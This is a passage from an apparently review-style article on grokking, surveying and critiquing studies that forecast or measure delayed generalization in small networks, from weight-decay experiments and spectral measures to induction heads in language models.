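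The runs covered three tasks. In parity matching, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity. In sparse parity, it receives 50 signs, three of which determine the answer. The third task was addition modulo 67. The normal weight decay was 5.0, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively, so the strongest pulse changed it by 5 to 17%.

Early in the plateau, the weight-decay pulses shifted the time of generalization in no consistent order. Later, the network generalized earlier the more a pulse raised weight decay, and later the more a pulse lowered it. In one parity-matching network, this ordering appeared around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance. That network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600.

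A steady decline in the weight norm does not explain the change. Throughout the plateau, the average norm in the 30 parity-matching runs stayed within about 4% of its value at the end of fitting. Changes in the norm and changes in the ordering had a median rank correlation of −0.03. The 4% figure does not apply to the other two tasks, where the norm fell more clearly late in training.

Lin and Wang also tested whether the pulses led to different solutions. They took the original network and a pulsed copy, each at the moment it first reached 95% test accuracy, and blended their weights in 51 proportions, from all of one to all of the other. If the test loss rises sharply between the two networks, a barrier separates their solutions. Early pulses often produced high barriers. Late pulses produced almost none, but they still shifted the timing. So an early change in weight decay can lead a network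 to a different solution, while a late one mostly changes when it reaches the same one.

Because the copies differed only in their weight decay during 500 epochs, the shifts are strong evidence that weight decay affects the timing of generalization late in the plateau. The experiment isn't a forecasting method, because the shifts are known only after the copies generalize, and a researcher would usually learn the answer sooner by letting the original run continue. It also doesn't show which part of the network weight decay acts on.

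The parity-matching runs are far from typical. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of those, 105 also had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise, and they used the first 30. For sparse parity, 24 of 508 networks met similar criteria. The selection does not seem to have created the pattern, because the pattern was particularly consistent in the 16 addition runs, which they did not screen.

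They also computed restricted and excluded loss for four parity-matching runs. The rule forms a checkerboard over the 48 × 48 grid of inputs, so restricted loss keeps only the average logit and the checkerboard part. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Excluded loss kept falling until around the time of generalization, when it rose. In contrast, the ordered response to pulses was in place roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

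Restricted loss therefore does not always lead by thousands of epochs, as it does in modular addition. Lin and Wang found almost no checkerboard in the last hidden layer until the transition, which suggests that it had not been growing inside the network before it affected the output. The difference may lie in the rule, since the Fourier algorithm can improve as each of several waves grows, while the checkerboard is a single pattern. Lin and Wang did not test this explanation.

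### Imposing structure on the hidden states

Weight decay affects every weight, so the pulses cannot show whether the formation of a particular structure sets the delay. In the preprint *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tried to impose the structure directly in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. An extra loss term pulls together the hidden states of examples in the same group and pushes apart those of examples in different groups.

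Howe compared three ways of grouping the examples. The first used their sum, a + b, which is the right answer to the task. The second used their difference, a − b, which needs the same waves but combines them differently. The third used random groups of the same sizes. Each run lasted up to 50,000 epochs.

| Training | Runs that generalized | Median epoch of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
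| Grouped by a + b, strength 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 |
| Grouped by a + b, strength 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 |
| Grouped by a + b, strength 1.0 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 |
| Grouped by a − b, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random groups, all strengths | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 |
| Ordinary, with the weight norm copied from the a + b runs | 0 of 15 | over 50,000 |

The content of the groups matters, since the same kind of extra loss allowed generalization with one grouping and prevented it with another. The evidence that the right structure shortens the delay is much weaker. Networks grouped by a + b generalized less reliably than ordinary ones, and their median time to generalize was later at every strength of the extra loss. At the highest strength, 6 of 10 seeds generalized sooner than the same seed in ordinary training, one of them 2.75 times sooner, but others stalled.

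Random groups also give a network a second set of arbitrary labels to memorize. At the highest strength, they delayed even the fitting of the training data to between epochs 10,000 and 15,000, so their failure may come partly from the extra memorization. Howe reports that in a companion study only 1 of 15 networks generalized when the groups were bands of similar size, a structure that a network can learn but waves express poorly. This supports the claim that the imposed structure has to suit the algorithm.

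The extra loss raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Howe tested whether the norm was responsible for the results by forcing ordinary networks to follow the same norm at every epoch. None generalized, and their logits grew until the softmax saturated. The groups therefore had an effect that the norm alone doesn't reproduce.

Howe then kept the a + b groups but held the norm at 45. All ten networks generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. It is unclear how much of this speed-up comes from the structure, because the comparison includes no networks trained with the fixed norm but without the groups, and Howe cites earlier work in which holding the norm down shortened the delay by itself.

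Howe also reports that signs of structure preceded generalization in all 95 runs. Only 51 of those runs generalized, and the statement is trivially true of the rest. In the 51, it is another lead over grokking, with the weakness that Sivasankar found. (Howe cites the first version of Sivasankar's preprint in support, before the withdrawal of its causal claim.)

### Forecasts from the loss, the norm and the settings

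Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues made an early attempt at predicting grokking in a 2023 preprint, *Predicting Grokking Long Before It Happens*. They used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict whether a network would grok, but not when.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, tried to predict the date. Their preprint treats the delay as the time that the weights need to shrink to a critical size. Let V be the sum of squared weights, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If weight decay acted alone, V would shrink by a fraction of about 2ηλ at each step. With AdamW, the measured rate is about a quarter of this, which a correction factor κ takes into account. The predicted delay after memorization is

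delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2 · κ · η · λ)

where V_mem is the value of V at memorization and V* its value when validation accuracy reaches 50%. Truong and colleagues set κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 from runs on arithmetic modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In that setting V_mem is about 11,800, so the formula gives 1.55 / 0.000504, or about 3,080 steps. The observed delay was about 2,800. The formula should come close here, since its constants come from the same setting, so the real test is on other settings.

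| Runs not used to set the constants | Number of runs | Average error | Average error of a formula that uses the final norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% | 32.8% |
| The same, plus networks without attention | 34 | 18.0% | 34.3% |
| The same, plus other primes | 46 | 23.3% | 37.4% |

Grokking times vary by about 20% between seeds with identical settings, so a formula of this kind can't do much better than the error in the first row. The errors are much larger for small primes, at 46% for modulus 67 and about 70% for modulus 53.

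The last column is a weak baseline. A simpler one assumes that the grokking time is inversely proportional to ηλ and scales it from the roughly 3,000 steps of the original setting. Compared with the median times that Truong and colleagues report for the nine settings in the first row, this rule is off by about 22% on average. The comparison with their 17.7% is rough, because that figure is an average over single runs, but it suggests that the learning rate and weight decay account for most of the 41-fold range in delays.

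One reason is that V* was always close to a fifth of V_mem in the preprint's one-layer transformers (ratio 0.195 ± 0.027). If the ratio were exactly constant, the logarithm in the formula would be constant too, so the formula would predict the delay from ηλ alone and give every seed the same forecast.

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the norm causes generalization. At the moment of memorization, they held the norm constant, switched off weight decay, or left training unchanged, with three seeds per condition. All three networks with unchanged training generalized, and none of the others did.

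In another condition, they multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at once. This lowers V by 19%, so the formula predicts generalization about 420 steps sooner. Generalization instead came a median of 80 steps later, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps sooner to 419 steps later. This is limited evidence from only three seeds, but it suggests that the size of the weights matters less than the process that shrinks them.

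Truong and colleagues explain the result by the direction of the weights. Rescaling leaves the proportions between the weights unchanged, but a network has to change those proportions to give different answers. They measured the angle between the current weights and the memorized ones. It was about 47° when untouched networks generalized, but reached only 10 to 13° in networks with a frozen norm or no weight decay.

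Grokking also does not always require a falling norm, since some of Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked while their norm rose. In parity matching, the norm barely moved until test loss began to improve.

Forecasts can also do without any internal signal. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. The best fit for the grokking time was

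T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

where H is the width and D the fraction of the table in the training set. Doubling the data shortens the time by a factor of about 4, and doubling the width by only 1.2. The fit explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time (R² = 0.732), or 82% with terms that let the settings interact.

A high R² on a logarithmic scale still allows large errors in steps. When Kataria left out all runs with one value of a setting and predicted them from the other runs, the interaction model was typically wrong by a factor of 1.43 to 1.58. If the forecast is 10,000 steps, an error by a factor of 1.5 means the true value is near 6,700 or 15,000. The worst tenth of the predictions were off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting left out.

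Random variation between seeds is usually smaller. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, and the median spread was 8%. The text gives 18% as the maximum, but the accompanying table lists 68% for one fast-generalizing configuration.

The two formulas differ on the effect of weight decay. Halving weight decay doubles the delay according to Truong and colleagues, but lengthens the total time by a factor of only 1.56 in Kataria's fit. The two studies used different networks, and Kataria's runs include training fractions up to 97%, where there is little or no delay, so neither set of exponents is safe to use on another type of network without checking.

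The weights shrink by a similar proportion in Kataria's runs and in the one-layer transformers. In Kataria's 14 tracked runs with a substantial delay, the norm at generalization was a median 0.42 times the norm at memorization. The corresponding ratio of squared norms is 0.18, close to the ratio of about a fifth in the one-layer transformers. The norm at memorization did not predict the grokking time in Kataria's runs (rank correlation 0.06), which is expected if the ratio is roughly constant.

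### Forecasts for individual runs

A formula based on the settings gives the same answer for every seed, so an internal measure would be most valuable if it could explain why one seed generalizes sooner than another. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, another single-author preprint, Howe (2026) tried to forecast such differences. He fixed the rules and pass marks in a public code repository before the data existed, though no outside registry checked them.

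The best results concern induction in small language models, which improves suddenly but is not grokking. A network that has learned induction can continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier copy and looking at what came next. Induction relies on an attention head that looks at the previous token (a word or symbol in the text), and this head forms before induction appears. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language, and they learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

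The time at which the previous-token head formed ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A training-loss threshold, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible, ranked them equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened. Either the correlation or the lead can therefore be misleading on its own.

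Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of a forecast interval and tested it on the other 15. The interval was 300 steps wide and designed to be right 90% of the time, and it contained the true step in all 15 test runs. Without looking inside the networks, an interval would have needed to be 1,750 steps wide to cover every run. The same rule also worked in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

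The rule relied on a fixed gap between the head forming and induction, but that gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. The ratio between the two times was more stable, so he switched to an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the head formed. The interval contained all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. If the head forms at step 5,500, the interval runs from 6,105 to 7,480, nearly as wide as the range of all 30 original runs.

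Howe also measured false alarms by building networks that could not learn induction. In the original language, the previous-token head formed in none of the ten networks trained without repeated text. In a language where attention to the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, so the forecast was wrong every time. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms.

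Howe studied grokking in 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, with no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe changed the training in ways that separated the weight norm from generalization, the norm alone gave no warning, and the combined forecaster lost most of its value. A simpler probe of the network's hidden features still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

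Some networks in the modular arithmetic set had formed the expected structure but could not generalize. They showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before generalizing, and no forecaster Howe tried kept its false alarm rate at or below 5%.

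## Measures that do not use the algorithm

Restricted loss, excluded loss and the synchronization score all depend on knowing how the trained network solves its task, which is unknown for most networks. Task-agnostic measures require at most the correct answers to some examples. Researchers compute them from a network's hidden states, its weights, or the shape of the loss around the current weights. Many of the newest appeared in 2026 preprints, several by a single author.

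### Hidden states and the output layer

The last step of a network multiplies a vector of hidden activity by an output matrix to produce the logits. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) treat everything before that step as the representation and the output matrix as the readout, and track them separately.

Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension:

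1. Group the examples by their correct answer, so that each answer has a cloud of hidden vectors.
2. Pick two clouds and project them onto a random subspace with n dimensions.
3. Check whether a flat boundary still separates the clouds, and repeat with other subspaces and pairs to find the probability p(n) that it does.
4. With N for the width of the hidden layer, compute

critical dimension = Σ_n [1 − p(n)], with n running from 1 to N

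The critical dimension is approximately the n at which p(n) jumps from near 0 to near 1. In practice, Chou and colleagues compute it by solving an equivalent optimization problem, using 30 points per cloud.

A low critical dimension means that almost any view of the hidden states separates the answers. This is stronger than having one good boundary, as the paper's toy example illustrates. Two round or stretched clouds of points lie 4 units apart and have a spread of 1 along the line that joins them. Only the spread perpendicular to that line varies. The accuracies below come from the paper's formula with these numbers.

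| Spread across the line | Best direction | Direction 45° away | Direction 80° away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 97.7% | 65.3% | 52.8% |

The best boundary is equally good in all three cases, but in the last one nearly every other direction is close to guessing.

Chou and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on addition modulo 113, the composition of rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity with 40 signs, using three seeds per setting. Critical dimension fell gradually. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had completed about 20 to 80% of its total fall on training examples and 5 to 50% on held-out ones. They take this as evidence against a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features would hardly change until grokking starts.

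The cosine waves in the original transformer also grew throughout the plateau, so the two methods give consistent results. But the early part of the fall includes the steps when the network is still fitting its training data. When only 5% of the fall on held-out examples comes early, the curve gives little warning.

For the readout, they compare two tables. One contains the inner products of all pairs of hidden vectors, which determine how training changes the output matrix. The other has a 1 wherever two examples share an answer and a 0 elsewhere. The more similar the tables are, the faster the network would learn correct answers if only the output matrix were trained. The similarity was higher for training examples than for held-out ones, and the gap was typically widest after the network had fit the training data but before test accuracy rose. The gap then shrank, and it was much smaller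 throughout in comparison runs without grokking. So during the plateau the updates to the output matrix favoured the training examples, as would be expected in the last layer if the network were memorizing.

Comparing a linear probe's accuracy with the network's own separates the quality of the hidden states from that of the output layer more directly. The probe is the output layer refit on frozen hidden states, as in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, here with strong weight decay. If the probe is much more accurate than the network, the output layer is limiting the network's accuracy.

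Chou and colleagues applied the probe to the grokking on handwritten digits reported in *Omnigrok*, where the starting weights are multiplied by more than four and the network trains on 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Before test accuracy rose, the gap between training and test accuracy was far wider for the network than for the probe, so the output layer was overfitting. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the hidden states were getting worse. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, both the delay and these signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that this example of grokking is an artefact of the readout, not a case of slowly improving features.

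Their supporting comparison is less convincing. They point out that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a much simpler method, easily reaches nearly 98%. If the 98% comes from the full training set, some of the difference is due to the network training on fewer images. Modular addition also needs a small training set and regularization to grok, so an unusual training setup does not by itself make a delay spurious. The stronger evidence is that the hidden states deteriorated on the digits and improved on the arithmetic tasks, even though both accuracy curves looked like grokking.

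### Rank, entropy and compression

The Fourier circuit uses few directions, so a network that builds it should become simpler in ways that a researcher can measure without knowing about waves. Effective rank does this for a weight matrix. If σ_i are the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions, then

s_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

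effective rank = exp(−Σ_i s_i · ln s_i)

An embedding that held five key frequencies at equal strength, each as a cosine and a sine, would have ten equal singular values and no other nonzero ones, so its effective rank would be 10. A 113 × 128 matrix of random numbers has an effective rank of about 73, according to a standard formula for random matrices.

Spectral entropy applies the same idea to hidden states. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, compute the covariance matrix of the hidden states for 512 training examples and take p_k as the share of its k-th eigenvalue in the total. With d = 128 dimensions,

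spectral entropy = −Σ_k p_k · ln p_k / ln d

The result lies between 0 and 1. Raising 128 to that power gives a number of directions, so an entropy of 0.78 corresponds to about 44 directions and an entropy of 0.61 to about 19.

In ten one-layer transformers trained on a fifth of the table for addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at generalization, around step 14,360. Truong and colleagues call 0.609 a critical threshold and report that the entropy falls below it in every run, on average 1,020 steps before generalization. However, they count those steps from the first drop of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps, not from when the entropy crosses 0.609. The entropy at generalization ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs, so at least one run generalized while still above the threshold. On the composition of permutations, the drop criterion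 gave advance detection in only five of ten runs.

They also turn the entropy into a forecast:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (entropy − 0.609)^1.65

The reported error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made at the last step before generalization. The more interesting claim is that forecasts are useful some 12,000 steps ahead, counted from the first time the error fell below 20%. At an entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 remaining steps, which is close to the average grokking time. An early forecast therefore amounts to guessing that the run will take the average time, which can be done without measuring entropy.

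At every training step, Truong and colleagues then replaced each hidden state with a mixture of 90% itself and 10% another example's, which keeps the entropy from falling as far. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. The mixing might have caused the delay by changing the weight norm, so they ran 30 more seeds in which they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of ordinary training. Of these, 28 generalized, on average 8,304 steps later than the baseline. The weight norm is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. The experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy, however, since the mixing also blurs the information about each example's answer and alters the gradients, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge could also delay generalization.

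Their most informative result is a case where the measure failed. They trained a network without attention on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that attention favours the right kind of features. However, networks without attention have learned modular addition in several other experiments, including those of He and colleagues and of Chughtai and colleagues, so the lack of attention alone can't explain the failure. Whatever the cause, hidden states can concentrate on a few directions that are useless for unseen inputs.

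A related approach measures how far the weights can be compressed without changing what the network does. Branton DeMoss and colleagues developed it in 2024. According to a summary by Truong and colleagues, DeMoss's group reached compression ratios of 30 to 40 and found that penalizing the spectral entropy of the weight matrices induces grokking. Their complexity measure rises during memorization and falls when the network generalizes. It is closer to the efficiency account than spectral entropy is, because a memorized table takes more information to store than a rule. However, it measures only how much information the weights contain, not the content of that information.

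### Measuring at the moment of generalization

Some studies measure a network's structure once, at the step where test accuracy rises, and compare the values across training conditions. Truong (2026) shows in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that this shortcut can give the wrong answer. Truong is also the first author of the spectral entropy preprint, so this paper is not an independent check on that work.

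Truong's main experiment used networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six seeds. Each network's weight norm was held at 1.00 to 1.40 times the norm at which ordinary training generalizes, and training ran for 200,000 steps. When a network reached 90% test accuracy, the effective rank of its embedding was typically 3 to 5 times its final value. In the networks that generalized fastest on addition, the rank fell from about 50 at that point to about 7.

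The embedding's effective rank at generalization was misleading in two neighbouring settings. With the norm held at 1.00, it fell from 46 at generalization to 42 at the end of training, and with the norm held at 1.05, it fell from 48 to 12. A random 59 × 128 matrix has an effective rank of about 47, so by this measure both embeddings still looked untrained when the networks had started to give correct answers. The network held at 1.00 never quite reached 100% test accuracy, and it was the only one whose embedding did not compress.

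The factor of 3 to 5 applies to these fixed-norm networks. Truong also compared three designs under ordinary weight decay, though with few seeds.

| Network | Rank at generalization divided by final rank | Share of the compression complete at generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | about 1.5 | 66% |
| Transformer without layer normalization | about 1.5 | 87% |
| The same transformer with layer normalization | about 3.2 | 25% |

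A larger set of transformers without layer normalization gave median ratios between 1.3 and 1.5. Truong suspected that layer normalization delays compression by making a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, and specified a test of this idea in advance. Rescaling the embeddings alone did not delay compression, which was 90% complete when the network generalized, so the suspicion was wrong.

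Truong also reports that compression comes after generalization, by 17,000 to 18,000 steps in the networks without attention and about 27,000 in the transformers. Some lag is inevitable because Truong dates compression to the first step *after* generalization at which the rank has covered 90% of the remaining distance to its final value. The last column of the table is more informative. In the transformer without layer normalization, the design closest to the original experiment, most of the compression happened before test accuracy rose, and the rank settled afterward. Truong presents the lag as a correction to David Yunis and colleagues, who had reported that low-rank solutions appear at the same time as generalization, but for this transformer the two accounts are fairly similar.

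Even a measure's final value can be temporary. In one setting, the rank held at about 22 after generalization, then much later fell to about 4 while the weight norm roughly doubled. The audit therefore also tests whether the measure is flat over the last stretch of training before using that stretch as a reference.

The same caution applies to mechanistic measures. The Gini coefficients of the original transformer rose sharply during cleanup, so measuring them at the start of cleanup would have understated how sparse the finished circuit was. The order of events also depends on the choice of measure. Sivasankar's synchronization often comes before grokking, while Truong reports that Tang and colleagues saw a topological feature of the embedding appear about 1,000 steps after grokking.

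### Distances between answers

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, a single-author preprint, proposes a simpler number, the inter/intra-class distance ratio. It uses the hidden states of up to 1,500 held-out examples, grouped by their correct answer:

ILDR = (average squared distance between the centres of two groups) / (average squared distance of an example from the centre of its own group)

Golwala takes the value at step 3,000 as a baseline and raises a flag when the ratio reaches 2.5 times that value.

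The flag requires little structure in the hidden states. With 97 possible answers, each group has about 15 examples, and the centres of such small groups differ by chance, so hidden states unrelated to the answer would score about 0.14. To reach 2.5 times that score, only about 9% of the variance in the hidden states has to depend on the answer. This share of variance is the same kind of quantity as the Fourier fraction of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, since grouping pairs by a + b groups them by answer. For modular addition, the Fourier fraction is therefore already a task-agnostic measure.

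For multiplication modulo 97, the flag came before 95% test accuracy in all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The networks generalized between steps 4,200 and 5,900. Golwala then varied the training set size, with one seed for each size.

| Share of pairs in the training set | Step of generalization | Step of the flag | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15,800 | 12,400 | 3,400 |
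| 30% | 3,800 | 3,300 | 500 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 3,500 | −500 |
| 50% | 3,100 | 3,100 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the baseline comes from step 3,000, so the flag can't appear earlier, and both networks had generalized by step 3,100. These two runs therefore don't show whether the hidden states changed first. Golwala argues that with plenty of data the hidden states and the answers improve at almost the same time, but the timing of the baseline is a simpler explanation.

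The flag also does not show how soon generalization will follow. In a test of early stopping, accuracy on held-out examples 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7.1% to 99.3% across five seeds. In a single run on permutation composition, the flag came at step 5,400 and generalization at step 20,200. Changing the learning rate or weight decay at the flag sped up or delayed generalization, but Golwala did not test the same changes at other times, so the effect may not depend on making them at the flag.

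### Curvature of the loss

Gradients can also serve as a measure, without any held-out data. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, another single-author preprint, takes two random batches of training examples, A and B. From the current weights, Xu makes one small gradient step on A and then one on B, and compares the endpoint with that of the same steps in the opposite order. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the two endpoints, g_A and g_B the gradients at the start and η the step size, then

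commutator defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η·g_A‖ · ‖η·g_B‖)

On a loss surface without curvature, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the order of the steps does not matter and the defect is zero. A large defect indicates curvature. Xu takes the median defect over five such pairs and defines the onset as the first time this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its initial level.

Xu tested the measure on two tasks outside arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it predicts the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets, after training on only 50 strings. In every run with a detectable onset, the onset came before generalization. (The paper gives 14 such runs for Dyck in some places and 15 in others.) The lead time followed a power law,

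lead time = C · (step of generalization)^α

with α about 1.18 for SCAN, 1.13 for Dyck and, from Xu's earlier work, 1.27 for modular arithmetic. Xu emphasizes that all three exponents are above 1, which means that slower runs get proportionally earlier warnings.

The power law is weaker evidence than it looks, because lead time is the step of generalization, t, minus the step of onset. If the onset always came at the same step c, the lead would be t − c, and its slope on a log-log plot would be t/(t − c), which is always greater than 1. One can test this effect on the 11 SCAN runs in Xu's table by setting the onset to step 1,000 in every run, regardless of what the network was doing.

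| Signal in the 11 SCAN runs | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | 1.18 | 0.990 |
| Alarm always at step 1,000 | 1.21 | 0.985 |

The fixed alarm reproduces the law almost exactly. The real onset does carry some information, since its rank correlation with the step of generalization across the same runs is about 0.69. Part of this correlation comes from the learning rate, which Xu varied by a factor of 100, because a lower rate delays both events. The relationship is less clear at a single learning rate. In the three Dyck runs at a rate of 0.001, the onset came at step 200 each time, while generalization came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

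The defect may also give false alarms. Xu reports that in modular arithmetic it also grew, by a factor of 30 to 50, in networks trained without weight decay that never generalized. This growth meets the tenfold part of the criterion, though the defect may not have exceeded 20, as the criterion also requires. The successful Dyck runs stood out because the differences between endpoints lined up with the directions in which the weights were moving. Researchers have used another landscape measure, the local learning coefficient, mainly in language models.

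### Generalization that later collapses

Most of these experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained two familiar set-ups for much longer: a small network without attention on a subset of the handwritten digits, and a transformer on modular addition. In both, test accuracy later fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. On the digits, without weight decay, test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had collapsed by about ten million.

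The preprint is inconsistent about how far test accuracy fell. According to the abstract, it fell to chance level for both models, but the caption to the digit training curves gives a test accuracy of 0.5, while guessing among ten digits would give 0.1. Accuracy on the digits fell less with weight decay. That result and the unchanged training data distinguish the collapse from ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues attributed to weight decay acting on less data.

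Prakash and Martin detect the collapse by looking for what they call correlation traps. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix at random and compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Random matrix theory predicts a range for these eigenvalues, and any that lie far above it count as traps. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the entries but destroys their arrangement, so a trap must come from a few extremely large weights. In the digit network, the number of traps grew as test accuracy fell. The method requires no training or test data.

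Their secondary measure, the exponent with which the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix tail off, is less reliable. Their theory gives 2 as the ideal value. In the digit networks, the average exponent was 4.0 before generalization, 2.9 at its peak and 1.1 after the collapse, so it was still above the ideal when the networks generalized best. In the transformer, the exponent rose during the collapse, so its direction of change depends on the network.

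Prakash and Martin also tested four earlier measures on the digits. One was the weight norm. Satvik Golechha had proposed the other three in 2024 for tasks outside arithmetic: activation sparsity (which reflects how many neurons are inactive), an entropy of the weights' absolute values, and an approximate measure of local circuit complexity. The four measures tracked the network through memorization and generalization but did not identify the later collapse.

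Nobody seems to have computed restricted or excluded loss through such a collapse. Both would be worth computing for modular addition, because they could show whether the Fourier circuit decays or something else outweighs it. The key frequencies would have to come from a checkpoint near the peak, since the network no longer generalizes at the last one. In Nanda's longer run of the original network, test loss rose late in training but restricted loss did not rise with it. This would fit the circuit being outweighed, but the rise may have another cause.

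### What each measure requires

The general measures differ from one another, as well as from the mechanistic ones, in how much information they use.

| Measure | Computed from | Correct answers needed | Must know the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, correlation traps | weights | none | no |
| Spectral entropy | hidden states on training examples | none | no |
| Commutator defect | gradients on training examples | training examples | no |
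| Critical dimension | hidden states | the examples measured | no |
| Linear probe gap | hidden states | training and held-out examples | no |
| ILDR | hidden states on held-out examples | held-out examples | no |
| Excluded loss | logits for all input pairs | training examples | yes |
| Restricted loss | logits for all input pairs | the examples measured | yes |

The probe gap and ILDR use the same held-out answers as an ordinary test score, so they are only worth computing if they change earlier or more smoothly than test accuracy does. Measures computed from weights or gradients don't need held-out answers, so they can be useful without meeting this condition, but they are the least closely related to what the network gets right.

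None of the general measures identifies what a network is learning. A transformer that adds angles and one that uses the pizza method could have the same effective rank. In 2024, Kenzo Clauw and colleagues used measures from information theory and concluded that grokking is an emergent phase transition, which describes the kind of change but not the circuit behind it. Chou and colleagues found that clouds of hidden states separate differently in networks with and without attention. They suggest using such differences to decide where to look for circuits, which would still have to be reverse-engineered.

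Researchers have also tested most of these measures on modular arithmetic, permutations and parity, where the solution was already known. The exceptions are SCAN, the Dyck task and the digits, but these have no reverse-engineered circuit to check a measure's rise or fall against. For modular addition, Truong and colleagues made such a check by computing how strongly the ten main directions of the hidden states correlate with cosine and sine waves in a + b. In five transformers, this correlation rose from 0.115 at the start to about 0.62 at generalization, almost in step with the fall in entropy. In the network without attention that never generalized, the correlation stayed below about 0.05, although the entropy fell much further.

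## Language models, where the algorithm is only partly known

Nobody fully understands how a language model computes its logits. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues described three ways progress measures might still be applied to such models. The most ambitious is to understand the mechanisms behind much of a large model's behaviour and turn parts of them into measures, as they had done for addition. They were unsure whether this would ever work at scale, or whether everything a large model does has an explanation that people can understand. They found it more plausible that researchers would fully understand small models and use that knowledge to track fragments of the same mechanisms in larger ones. If people cannot understand even the fragments, automated methods might still produce useful measures that nobody understands. Nanda and colleagues also hoped for measures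 that do not depend on the task.

Most of the evidence so far comes from borrowed fragments and automated methods.

### Induction heads, a mechanism borrowed from small models

The best-studied part of the algorithm is induction, whose emergence Howe forecast from the previous-token head. If a text has mentioned "Harriet Vane" and "Harriet" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Vane". The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, first adds to each position a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to the position whose record matches the current token, which is the position just after the earlier "Harriet", and copies the token there.

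On random tokens with one repeated stretch, neither a previous-token head nor an induction head lowers the loss without the other, yet networks learn both. Nanda and colleagues suggest that an induction head gains slightly from any head that spreads its attention evenly over earlier tokens, because a little of that head's output comes from the previous token. This would let training improve both heads together.

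Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through training with a prefix-matching score. The researcher feeds the model a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row, usually with n = 50, and computes for each head

prefix-matching score = (1/n) · Σ_i A(i, i − n + 1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j when the model is at position i. Position 51 holds the same token as position 1, for example, so the score counts the attention from position 51 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of which words follow which is of no use.

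*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) recounts the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. In attention-only models with one to three layers, induction heads appeared at the same time as in-context learning improved, measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Removing the heads made in-context learning worse by this measure.

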